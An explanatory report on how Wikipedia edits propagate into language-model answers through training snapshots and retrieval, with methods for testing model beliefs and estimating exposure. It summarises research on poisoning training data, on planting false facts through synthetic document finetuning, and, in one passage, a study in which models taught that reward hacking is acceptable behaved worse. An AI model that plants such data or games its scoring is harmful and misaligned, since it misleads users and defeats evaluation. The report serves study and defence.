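# How corrections and manipulations of reference sources propagate into language model beliefs

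## How an edit to a reference page reaches a model's answers

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its developer trains it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. Many of the facts they state come from reference sources, which are used by people and machines as a record of fact, such as Wikipedia, its companion database Wikidata, and the scientific literature.

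Anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, and an edit can reach a chatbot's answer through training or retrieval. Training takes months, while retrieval, in which the system looks up text as it answers, can take less than an hour. The remedy for a wrong fact in an answer depends on which route it took. Separating the two routes also makes it possible to define a model belief sensibly, as a claim that the model, with retrieval switched off, asserts or favours consistently across different wordings and uses when it draws inferences. The term does not imply that the model is conscious.

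The Tarn Street Museum, an invented example, is a small local museum whose Wikipedia page gives 1911 as its founding year. On the evening of 30 April, an editor changes the year to 1897. The dates and numbers in this example are also invented. Which year is right does not matter yet, because no stage of the process checks the page against the museum's own records.

### From the page to the weights

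Wikipedia stores the edit as a new revision, a saved version of the page that records the time and the editor. On most pages, readers see the change at once. Another editor may then revert it, or undo it with a further edit. Editors tend to remove blatant damage quickly. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, told Business Insider that editors deal with most vandalism within ten minutes, according to onyxdigital's blog post *The correction runs on a different clock*.

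Other reverts take much longer. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied data poisoning, which means placing text in training data to change a model's behaviour. They identified reverts on English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 by the wording of editors' comments, and measured the time between each revert and the edit immediately before it. Roughly 35% of reverts came after more than half an hour and 32% after more than an hour, so an edit that lasts half an hour will probably last an hour. These figures cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted, and a changed year on a page that few people watch may never be reverted.

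Carlini and colleagues explain that the next step, collection, uses snapshots of the whole encyclopedia rather than the live site when a training set draws on Wikipedia. Wikimedia published snapshots twice a month at the time of their study, and the *Wikimedia Downloads* page now describes a monthly schedule. Copying English Wikipedia took nearly a day in 2022, and the articles were copied in an order regular enough for an outsider to predict when a given page would be reached. Suppose the Tarn Street page is copied on 1 May and a local historian restores 1911 on 3 May. The page's history now records that 1897 stood for three days, but the snapshot contains 1897 and no trace of the revert.

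A revert therefore does not change a snapshot that has already been saved. It only creates a new revision on Wikipedia's servers, and thousands of people may already have downloaded the snapshot. June's snapshot will contain 1911 again, but a developer who trains on May's file will train on 1897. A snapshot can also miss a good edit in the same way. If the historian's change had been an improvement, May's file would have missed it by two days.

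The text can also reach a model through a crawl, an automated collection of web pages such as a release of Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. Many websites republish Wikipedia articles and are slow to update them. In 2005 a hoax biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler stayed on Wikipedia for about four months, and after editors replaced it, the false text remained for another three weeks on sites that had copied it. A crawl in those weeks would have collected the hoax from pages that Wikipedia editors could not correct.

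Developers then discard most of what a crawl brings in. The most complete measurement of this stage used reader comments on web pages, not encyclopedia articles. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) inserted comments into stored copies of real pages and ran them through the tools behind Dolma 3, an openly published training collection. Conversion to plain text kept 72% of the comments. Of the pages with those comments, 29% passed rules on features such as length and repetition, 40% of the remainder passed language checks, and 47% of what was left passed a quality classifier. Together, these rates imply that about one in 25 inserted comments survived.

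The museum's page should fare much better. Graf and colleagues note that developers typically train quality classifiers on signals such as resemblance to Wikipedia, so a filter that removes a comment thread may well favour an encyclopedia article, even one with a wrong date. The filters grade whole documents, and a single altered year hardly changes how a document looks.

Removing duplicates did not affect whether the comments survived, but it could matter for Tarn Street. A filter that looks for exact copies treats the 1897 page and the 1911 page as two documents and keeps both. A looser filter may keep only one, for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Some developers also have a model reword web text before training, which removes the original sentence but not necessarily the claim. In the tests by Graf and colleagues, about two thirds of the planted claims that favoured one company or product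 over another kept their meaning after rewording.

Each time the words "the Tarn Street Museum, founded in" appear, training adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the year that follows more probable. It does not store the year as a separate record under the museum's name. If one document continues with 1897 and three with 1911, the adjustments conflict, and the finished model may favour either year or give sometimes one and sometimes the other. The outcome depends on the training mixture and on exposure. The training mixture is the list of sources a model is trained on, with the share of each. Exposure is the number of times a given claim appears in training, counting copies and repeated passes over the same text. Claims about a museum this obscure may have so little exposure that the model learns no founding year and produces a plausible guess when someone asks. An investigator can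 easily mistake such a guess for the effect of an edit.

Post-training follows this first and longest phase and turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers use example conversations and ratings of answers, hardly any of which would mention Tarn Street. Even so, post-training can change how strongly a learned claim affects the model's output. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text seeded with statements that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave the favoured company's version of a sentence a higher probability. At the highest dose, seeded statements made up one token in a thousand (a token is a word or piece of a word). This raised the share by 19 percentage points in their largest model, which has 1.3 billion weights. After post-training on clean conversations, the gain was 2.6 points. In their smallest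 model, which has 65 million weights, the gain fell only from 18.6 to 7.4 points.

Those numbers can't safely be applied to the museum, because commercial models are far larger than any in the experiment and a preference between two manufacturers is different from a date. A smaller gain also doesn't establish that the association has gone from the weights, since post-training may only have made it less likely to appear in that kind of test. The experiment does support testing the finished assistant, because its answers can differ from those of the underlying text predictor.

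Suppose the developer releases the assistant in December. With retrieval off, a user asks when the Tarn Street Museum opened, and the assistant answers 1897, seven months after the historian corrected the page.

### Retrieval, the faster route

With retrieval on, the system turns the same question into a search, fetches a few pages or stored copies of them, and adds passages from them to the model's input before the model answers. The model's weights don't change. If the Tarn Street page contains 1897 when the system fetches it, the answer probably will too, even if the model's training text contained only 1911.

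In the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), technology journalist Thomas Germain described publishing an invented ranking of the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists on a personal website. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google Search were all repeating it, although no developer had trained a new model in the meantime. It must have helped that no other page covered the subject, and hardly any pages cover a subject like a small museum's founding year.

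At 09:47 UTC on 12 August 2026, someone edited Sam Altman's Wikipedia page to say that the OpenAI chief executive had died that day. Kolbe, Bri and colleagues (2026) record in *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* that editors reverted the change 42 minutes later, by which time Google Search had picked it up and was presenting Altman as dead. The reports concern Google Search, not chatbots, so the episode is evidence about lookup in general, but an assistant that consults the same page or index has the same weakness.

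Google Search kept showing the false date of death after the edit was reverted, though not for long. Android Authority's *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (2026), published at 4:19 p.m. Eastern time the same day, just under ten hours after the first revert, reported that the date was gone. Public timestamps do not show exactly when it disappeared, according to tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died*. Even a very fast revert can come too late to keep an error out of Search. In May 2018, somebody added "Nazism" to the ideologies listed on the California Republican Party's page. Poynter (2018) reported that an editor removed it within a minute, but that Google had apparently copied the page before the removal.

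Many people were watching Altman's page. Editors changed it 22 times on 12 August, compared with five times in the whole month before, and soon restricted editing to established accounts. Tarn Street would get no such attention. A model that uses retrieval stops repeating an error soon after somebody removes it from the page, but until then it will keep giving 1897 to everyone who asks.

### Why the two routes need different repairs

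Retrieval fetches sources at or near the time of each answer, so an edit shows up quickly and disappears quickly once the page is reverted and the search index refreshes. Training uses a snapshot of the sources, and an edit affects answers only after the snapshot is taken, the data is prepared, and the model is trained and released. The weights then keep whatever they took from the text for as long as anyone uses that model. Where planted text has influenced this first phase, Graf and colleagues write, mitigation "may require retraining models from scratch". No developer will do that to correct what a model says about one museum. In practice the repair waits for the developer's next model trained on newer or different data, and it succeeds only if that data contains enough of the better version.

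A single answer from a chatbot with web access can't show what the model learned in training, because the answer may come from a retrieved page. An assistant may fetch the restored page and answer 1911 while its weights still favour 1897, then go back to 1897 when the search fails or the user turns it off. A model that learned the right year can also repeat a wrong one from a page vandalised that morning.

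### Kinds of edit

The edit to the Tarn Street page could be any of four kinds, and people who argue over Wikipedia often use the terms for them loosely.

A correction is an edit that brings a page closer to what good evidence supports. For example, a volunteer finds council minutes that record the museum's founding in 1897, changes the year on the page and cites the minutes.

Vandalism is deliberate damage, such as when somebody enters 1066 as a joke. Wikipedia's essay *Avoid the word "vandal"* quotes the site's policy that "any good-faith effort to improve the encyclopedia is not vandalism", even if the effort is misguided or goes against what other editors have agreed.

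In an honest dispute, editors disagree about what the evidence supports. The museum's collection first opened to visitors in a schoolroom in 1897, but the trust that runs the museum dates from 1911. Two editors, each with a respectable source, keep reversing each other's changes to the founding year. A snapshot taken during the dispute will contain whichever year was on the page at the time.

Coordinated steering is organised editing meant to shift readers' or models' beliefs towards a chosen view, whether or not each edit is true. For example, a marketing firm wants Tarn Street to count as the county's oldest museum, so it uses six accounts to put 1897 on the museum's page, the town's page and a list of regional museums, hoping chatbots will repeat it to tourists.

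The last definition deliberately does not depend on whether the edits are true. If the marketing firm is right about 1897, its edits are all true but still form a campaign. A volunteer who misreads a worn plaque and enters 1917 has made a false edit that nobody organised. Checking the date requires evidence about the museum, such as minutes, deeds and newspapers of the time, while identifying a campaign requires evidence about the editors, such as who paid them and whether they acted together. Editors who judge a date by who added it may revert a true date because it came from a paid account, or leave a false one because it came from a well-meaning volunteer, and the error can then end up in the next snapshot.

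Accurate edits can also mislead in combination. If the firm's accounts add every flattering fact about the museum and remove every unflattering one, each remaining sentence may match its source while the page as a whole gives a false impression. Reviewers who check edits one at a time will not detect this.

### The questions an investigator asks

Someone who sees a chatbot answer 1897 and suspects that the edit of 30 April is the cause can work through six questions in order. An early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

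1. What does the model believe? The investigator asks for the year in many wordings with retrieval off. If 1897 appears only with retrieval on, the fault lies in a live page or a search index, and there is no training history to trace.
2. Where did the model learn it? Wikipedia is one candidate among several. A newspaper may have printed 1897 independently, or may have copied it from Wikipedia and then served as Wikipedia's source for it, a loop known as citogenesis.
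3. Which version of the page did the training text contain? The year 1897 stood for three days, so the edit can explain the answer only if a snapshot or a crawl caught the page, or a copy of it, in that state.
4. How strongly did that version count? One altered page against dozens of documents with 1911 is a weak explanation. One altered page that supplied nearly all the model's exposure to the museum is a strong one.
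5. Was the edit sound? Here the investigator takes up truth and coordination, separately, and may find that the chatbot is right and the restored page wrong.
6. What should be done? If the year is false and the fault lies in retrieval, a revert and a refreshed index will probably be enough. If the model learned it in training, the useful work is to get the right year, with a good source, onto the pages that the next snapshot will copy.

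## Testing what a model believes about a disputed fact

One answer of 1897 from an assistant is not enough to establish what the model believes. A proper test has seven steps.

1. Turn retrieval off. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can run on a computer with no internet connection. For a closed model, the nearest equivalent is the developer's programming interface with every search tool disabled.
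2. Write the two versions of the claim so that they differ only in the disputed part: "The founding year of the Tarn Street Museum is 1897", and the same sentence with 1911.
3. Ask in many wordings, say 20, and keep them fixed so that later models can face the same test. Include questions, sentences to complete, and choices between the two years in both orders.
4. Compare the probabilities the model gives to the two versions.
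5. Ask questions whose answers depend on the claim. In which year did the museum celebrate its centenary? Did it exist when Queen Victoria died in 1901? Asking whether it existed when the First World War began is useless, because both years give the same answer.
6. Challenge the answer and see whether it holds. Challenge some undisputed facts as well, since a model that gives those up too is only yielding to the user.
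7. Repeat all of this on the base model, meaning the text predictor before post-training, and on the finished assistant, where both are available.

A page's revision history can supply the two versions. For *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) searched the edit logs of controversial Wikipedia articles for reverts and took the pair of words each revert swapped. They dropped pairs involving anonymous editors, because these were likely to be vandalism, and pairs of near-synonyms. A language model wrote a question for each remaining pair and human annotators checked the results, leaving 694 questions with two competing answers. The annotators agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement), so even people looking for real disputes have trouble recognising them in an edit log.

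### The log-probability measure

The probability a model gives to a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum. For a wording *w*:

ln P(answer | *w*) = ln P(first token | *w*) + ln P(second token | *w*, first token) + …

The preference between the two versions is then the difference:

D(*w*) = ln P(1897 | *w*) − ln P(1911 | *w*)

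D is positive when the model gives 1897 a higher probability than 1911, and negative when it gives 1897 a lower one. Raising *e* to the power D gives the ratio of the two probabilities, so a D of 1.2 means that 1897 is about 3.3 times as probable as 1911. The investigator averages D over all the wordings and also counts how many wordings give a positive D and how many give a negative one.

The sum has to cover every token of the answer. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) points out that OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, splits the year 2002 into "200" and "2". If a model splits 1897 the same way, the first token is "189", and comparing first tokens alone would only compare the 1890s with the 1910s. Each extra token also tends to lower the sum, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage. Presenting the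 answers as lettered options avoids this, provided the letters are swapped in half the wordings.

A D of zero can mean that the model has learned both years, giving each a probability of 0.45, for example, or that it has learned neither, giving each 0.01. The sum of the two probabilities distinguishes these cases. D also needs a baseline, because a model may give 1911 a higher probability than 1897 for any small museum. To estimate the baseline, the investigator uses the same wordings to ask the model about several museums that don't exist, then subtracts the average D for those museums from the D for Tarn Street.

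Many closed models don't return probabilities, so researchers can instead sample many answers to each wording and count how often each answer appears. Marjanović and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and used a second model to group them by meaning, so that "1897" and "the year of Victoria's Diamond Jubilee" would count as the same answer.

### An illustration with 20 wordings

The numbers in this example are invented. An investigator first asks, "When did the Tarn Street Museum open?" The model's answer is 1897, with a D of +1.2. That answer alone would suggest that the edit of 30 April had reached the model, but the investigator also tests the other 19 wordings.

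| Kind of wording | D for each of five wordings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | +1.2, +0.4, −0.3, +0.6, −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Sentences to complete | −1.1, −0.7, −1.6, −0.2, −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Choices between the two years | +0.3, −1.3, −0.8, −1.0, −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Tasks that need the year, such as a caption | −1.5, −0.6, −2.0, −1.7, −1.2 | −1.4 |

The model gives 1911 a higher probability than 1897 in 16 of the 20 wordings. The overall mean is −0.75, which makes 1911 about twice as probable. If the scores for invented museums average −0.15 on the same wordings, the difference is −0.60, and the model leans towards 1911. If they average −0.70, the difference is only −0.05, and the model has probably learned no date for this museum.

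The wordings with a positive D are worth rechecking, because the investigator may have been asking about two different events. Suppose the three direct questions among them all use "open", while the other two use "found". The model may then be right about both the collection's opening and the trust's founding.

The choice of test questions can reverse a published finding. Using the DYNAMICQA benchmark, Marjanović and colleagues reported that facts which change over time are harder to shift by showing the model a contrary passage, while earlier work with a rival benchmark, MULAN, found them easier to shift. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, reproduced both results and then tried each study's method on the other's questions. On MULAN's own questions, a supplied statement changed Llama 2 Chat's memorised answer for 52% of changeable facts and 39% of fixed ones.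 On DYNAMICQA's questions, with the same measure, the figures were 27% and 44%. Dey and colleagues think wording is probably part of the explanation, since MULAN had five templates for each relation and DYNAMICQA had one. The two benchmarks also differed in which facts they classed as changeable. These experiments measure how models respond to supplied text, which is narrower than belief, but the results of a belief test built on one template could also depend on its wording.

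### Whether the model uses the claim and defends it

The best evidence on the inference questions and the challenges comes from experiments in which researchers plant a false fact in a model and then measure how firmly the model believes it (usually called belief depth). A planted fact is a fair substitute for one learned in the ordinary way, at least for evaluating the tests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether the planting worked takes essentially the same methods as checking any of the model's other beliefs.

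Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to absurdities, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared three methods. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that another model wrote. The second was a direct edit to the weights. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model further on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

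One study tested whether models used planted facts by giving them tasks in which the facts mattered indirectly. A model given the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that received planted facts through a prompt or through training on documents applied them in such tasks, except for the most absurd facts. Facts planted by directly editing a model's weights mostly failed to carry over to these tasks.

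The two methods that had passed gave different results when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the planted fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while document-trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a test on another model, Qwen3-32B. Belief in the absurd facts was brittle and varied by test. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it, so either test alone would have been misleading.

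These experiments also support the log-probability measure. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question predicted fairly well how deeply the model would come to believe it, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests (1 would be perfect prediction). Asking the model to rate the false fact's plausibility out of ten predicted this less well. For some recent events, the original model already favoured the false version because the true event had been surprising. A model's preference for 1897 is therefore weak evidence that an edit influenced it, unless a model that could not have seen the edit doesn't share that preference.

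Models typically came to believe a planted fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens, which is far more than anyone has written about Tarn Street. But those documents had to overturn something the model had already learned, in a short burst of extra training, so the figure is weak evidence of how many copies an obscure date needs in ordinary training. Surprisingly, planting plausible facts worked about as well even when every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false.

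A model's uncertainty about a fact is a poor predictor of how it will respond to a passage that contradicts its answer. In DYNAMICQA, the variety of answers Llama 2 gave to questions about changing facts did not correlate with how much a contrary passage then shifted its answers (r = 0.003). Llama 2 kept its own answer despite a contrary passage 9.4% of the time for disputed facts and 6.2% of the time for static ones. The other two models in the study had smaller gaps in the same direction.

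Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that would treat any fact placed in its prompt as its own knowledge. They counted a response as belief only if it acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training with documents on 10,000 different facts, but the belief was weaker under pushback than in models trained on a single fact. The original model scored low because, although it often went along with a false fact, it almost always said where the fact had come from. A tester who scores only the year in the answer would miss this attribution.

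### When the readings disagree

Different tests can give different results for the same model, and further training makes this more likely. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in subjects such as mathematics and cooking. The model then gave wrong answers to open questions, but still assigned higher probability to the true answers in multiple-choice questions.

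They went on to train models on false versions of 12 recent events and read their internal activations with a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that scores how true a statement looks based on those activations. Their measure, which resembles D with a control, is the average score of true statements minus the average score of false ones, divided by the spread of scores on unrelated prompts. Every model asserted its false fact, so the answers alone didn't reveal the difference the probe found between two kinds of training data. When the data described a world in which the false fact was true, this measure usually fell below zero, meaning the false version had displaced the true one internally. When the data came from a model instructed to assert the false fact, more of the original belief survived.

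Van Adrichem and colleagues show the gap between a base model and its assistant most clearly. They tested one belief, the current year, in two ways. They asked models for the year outright, and they had models continue phrases such as "In 2022 there" to see at which year the verb changed from past to present or future tense. The base versions of OLMo 2 switched tense at 2023 or 2024, close to the end of their training data in December 2023. Asked outright, they gave scattered answers that averaged 2011 for the smaller model and 2016 for the larger. After post-training, the models answered 2023 however the question was worded. A prompt that specified a different year changed the stated answer in 94.6% of 351 cases and the tense in only 1.7%.

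If the same is true of a disputed date, a correction made during post-training could change what an assistant says about the museum without changing how the date affects the captions and timelines it writes. None of these studies tested a museum date, and the current year is an unusual fact because verb tenses reflect it throughout the training text. Still, this possibility is a good reason to include tasks that depend on the date without asking for it.

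A model that passes all the behavioural tests may still not hold the belief in every respect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The model expressed this view when asked, applied it in related tasks and kept it when challenged. They then trained it to exploit faulty coding tests. If the model had fully held this view, learning to cheat on tests should not have made it behave badly elsewhere. A short prompt with the same message did prevent that, but the document-trained models behaved worse than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale of misconduct against 0.25 to 0.36.

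Whether cheating is acceptable is a very different kind of question from when a museum opened. In a separate experiment, documents that created a new association, rather than overriding an old one, did steer later learning as intended. This result is mildly reassuring for obscure dates, because the model has little to override. For well-known facts, a passing score is better evidence of how the model answers than of how it will respond to further training.

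### Telling memory from the prompt

Internal activations can also help determine whether an answer came from training or from text in the prompt, including retrieved text. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to make this distinction in three open models with seven or eight billion weights each. Examples with a known source were hard to get, so they took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether each model could supply a name from the passage without seeing it. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so a correct answer had to come from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, and the answer had to come from the passage.

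The best classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.95 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both kinds of answer count equally. Classifiers given the passages but not the activations reached about 0.66, so wording accounts for only part of the signal. A simpler version also transferred to two other sets of questions with 92% to 99% accuracy. When Brink and colleagues planted the right answer in an irrelevant passage, the simpler version scored 0.72 and a more complex classifier fell to 0.54, close to guessing.

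Brink and colleagues left numbers and dates out of their training examples, so someone would have to validate the classifier on years before trusting it with the Tarn Street founding date. Even if the classifier returned "prompt", the model may well have learned 1897 in training and not needed to recall it. When the model had the answer both in memory and in the passage, the classifier attributed 87% of answers to the passage. Each model also needs its own classifier with access to its activations, so outside investigators can't use the method on closed models.

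### False readings

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a lower value means the text is more expected. Comparing the perplexity of the 1897 page with that of the 1911 page is a poor test of which date the model believes, because perplexity averages over every token on the page. If the model assigns 1897 twenty times the probability of 1911, the perplexity of a 400-token page changes by less than 1%. A model may also predict a false sentence easily because the sentence appeared in many training articles debunking it. Perplexity across saved versions of a page is more useful for working out which version a model learned. D is also a prediction score and shares some of these weaknesses, so the questions that depend on the claim matter.

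Dropping refusals distorts the count. On events after the model's training data ended, Slocum and colleagues found that the untouched model declined to answer about half the time and the document-trained model about a fifth of the time, and they scored only the remaining answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 replies include 50 refusals, 40 answers of 1897 and 10 of 1911. Then 1897 makes up 80% of answers but 40% of replies, and readers need both figures. A refusal or a hedge can also hide a clear preference. If the developer exposes probabilities, D will often reveal it. Otherwise, a forced choice between the two years is the next best test.

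A reply such as "sources differ, with some giving 1897 and others 1911" belongs in its own category, because scoring it as whichever year comes first would attribute to the model a belief it didn't express. When the dispute is genuine, this reply may be the most accurate answer. To find out whether the model leans toward one year, the investigator can ask it to write something with room for only one, such as the text of a plaque. If the model writes 1897, that shows a lean but doesn't invalidate its description of the dispute.

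Finally, a closed model may search the web without any visible sign, in which case the test measures the content of a web page rather than the model's belief. Asking about a minor event from the past week is a quick check, because a model that answers correctly must have had access to recent text. A failure to answer is weaker evidence that the system doesn't search, since it may search only for some questions. If the answer changes from 1897 to 1911 within hours of an edit to the museum's page, the new answer most likely comes from retrieval.

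## Estimating how much of a model's knowledge comes from Wikipedia

Once the tests show that a model believes the Tarn Street Museum dates from 1897, an investigator can ask whether it could have learned this from Wikipedia. The weights don't record sources, so the investigator has to reason from what developers publish about their training text and from experiments on how recall depends on that text. Wikipedia's share of the training text is a poor guide on its own, because Wikipedia can be a tiny part of the whole and still supply nearly all the text about one small museum.

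### Share of the mixture and number of passes

Wikipedia's share of training text has fallen since 2018, when Google researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words from books. Wikipedia was about 76% of that text, and training made about 40 passes over the whole set. In 2020, Wikipedia made up 3% of OpenAI's training mixture for GPT-3. It also made up about 1.5% of the Pile, an open collection that the research collective EleutherAI released that year and that includes three passes over English Wikipedia. The first version of Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its original OLMo models, had roughly three trillion tokens. About 4.3 billion of them, or 0.14%, came from Wikipedia and its textbook offshoot Wikibooks.

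The share is even lower in the institute's later collection, Dolma 3 Mix. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list 2.51 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks out of 5.93 trillion, or 0.04%. The share has fallen because developers have added far more text from the web, not because Wikipedia has shrunk.

For a single fact, the number of passes is more informative than the share, because the share falls whenever a developer adds text on unrelated subjects. The sum is simple:

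passes = tokens read from the source ÷ tokens available in the source

Ettinger and colleagues started with 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks and trained on 2.51 billion, so they used each token 0.68 times on average. Repeating this calculation for the other sources shows how heavily Wikipedia was sampled relative to them.

| Source in Dolma 3 | Tokens available (billions) | Tokens read (billions) | Passes |
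|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 |
| Computer code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 |
| Papers in LaTeX, a typesetting format | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.68 |
| General web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 |
| Everything | 9,310 | 5,930 | 0.64 |

A figure below one means that some pages were left out. Of the 6.67 million documents in the Wikipedia and Wikibooks source, 4.24 million contributed at least one token to the mixture. If the sampling was random, a page such as Tarn Street's had roughly a one in three chance of not appearing through this source.

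Calculating how many passes a model makes over Wikipedia requires the size of the original source, before sampling. Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026), who trained a different family of models on Dolma 3 Mix in *SwaFlow*, put the mixture's Wikipedia slice at 2.7 billion tokens. That figure counts the text the Olmo developers had already sampled, using another tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Dividing about 2.4 billion tokens (0.04% of 5.93 trillion) by 2.7 billion gives 0.9, but this compares the slice with itself and doesn't mean the model read nearly all of Wikipedia. Training length also matters. A model that stops after two trillion tokens of this mixture, as most SwaFlow models do, reads about 30% of the slice, or a fifth of the original source.

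### Does Wikipedia get extra weight?

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) write in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that Wikipedia is in "virtually all" training mixtures and is "often up-weighted". OpenAI up-weighted it for GPT-3, whose training made 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but less than half a pass through the main web crawl. A sentence on Wikipedia therefore appeared in training about eight times as often, on average, as a sentence from the crawl.

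Olmo 3's main training phase hardly favored Wikipedia. Relative to the amount of text available, Wikipedia was weighted about 1.2 times as heavily as general web pages, and its share of the mixture (0.042%) was almost the same as its share of the available text (0.040%). The extra weight went to mathematics and code. The developers also sorted web text by quality and repeated the top-rated pages up to seven times, which gave those pages far more weight than Wikipedia.

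Ettinger and colleagues explain that a small source, however good, may have little effect on a training run of trillions of tokens, so they prefer to save such sources for a later stage. Much of Olmo 3's exposure to Wikipedia comes in that later stage.

### What later stages and copies add

After the main phase, Olmo 3 went through midtraining, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text. For this stage, the developers had another model, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. This material makes up 3.0 billion tokens, or 3% of the stage, which is more than the 2.51 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the main phase. Across both stages, text taken or generated from Wikipedia makes up about 0.09% of the training tokens, roughly double its share of the main phase alone.

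The questions had a narrower purpose than teaching facts. In a trial run, they raised scores on a group of question-answering benchmarks by nearly two points, mainly on tests where the model answers from a passage in front of it. Estimates of exposure should still count them, since a question about the museum's founding year repeats the year. Their timing may also matter, as Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The last stage before post-training, which teaches the model to handle long documents, drew on the same pools of text and may have repeated some of the questions.

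Apertus, an open Swiss model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens that include text in 1,811 languages, with a multilingual Wikipedia corpus among the sources. Its developers do not list that corpus in the first four training stages, which cover 13.5 trillion tokens, so it probably came in near the end, as the Wikipedia questions did for Olmo 3. Wikipedia also influenced the training data indirectly, because the web collection that supplied most of the other languages had used the same corpus to choose the common words by which its filter recognises ordinary prose. The amount of web text drops quickly outside the 20 or so languages that have the most. In a language with few websites, the local Wikipedia may well be a large part of a model's training text in that language, even when its share of the whole mixture is negligible.

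Deduplication limits how many copies of Wikipedia articles from other websites end up in a model's training data, though a remaining copy can be given more weight than the original. Olmo 3's developers removed exact and near copies from the web text, then repeated the top-rated pages. They trained their quality classifier on instructions, chat and plain-language explanations rather than encyclopedia articles, so it is hard to guess how it would rank a copied article.

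### An exposure sum for one fact

This illustration uses the real numbers of passes above but invented document counts. Suppose the founding year of the Tarn Street Museum appears on its Wikipedia page, on one website that copied the page, and in one question generated for midtraining. Three local newspaper pages also give a year, based on their own reporting. Multiplying each count by the average number of passes for that kind of text gives the expected exposure.

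| Where the year appears | Documents | Passes | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Copy on another website | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Generated question | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Newspaper pages | 3 | 0.55 | 1.65 |

Wikipedia accounts for 1.94 of an expected 3.59 exposures, or 54%, although its official share of the mixture is 0.04%. If the classifier had put the copied page in the top group and the developers had repeated it seven times, Wikipedia's share of exposures would rise to 84%. For the date of the French Revolution, which appears on many thousands of independent pages, Wikipedia's share would be very small.

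Counting the documents is harder than multiplying them because a text search for the museum's full name misses sentences that call it "the museum", and a search for a short name also returns other places. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) compared text search with an index that links each mention to the person, place or thing it refers to, which distinguishes "Buffalo" the city from "Buffalo" the football team. As the number of retrieved passages grew, the precision of text search fell to 84%, or to 27% when it also searched for nicknames, while the index stayed above 97%. An exposure count from text search therefore needs a manual check of a sample.

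### Recall rises with frequency

Estimates of exposure are useful because exposure predicts, though loosely, what a model recalls. Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2023 that models answer a question correctly more often when the question's subject and its answer appear together in more training documents, and several later studies have found the same pattern.

To isolate this relationship for Wikipedia, Gottesman and colleagues trained the 12 models in the LMEnt suite only on English Wikipedia. The models have 170 million to one billion weights and were trained for one to six passes over the text. The researchers marked about 400 million mentions of more than seven million entities (people, places and other named things), so they could tell which entities appeared in the training text at each step. They tested the models on PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous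 to obscure.

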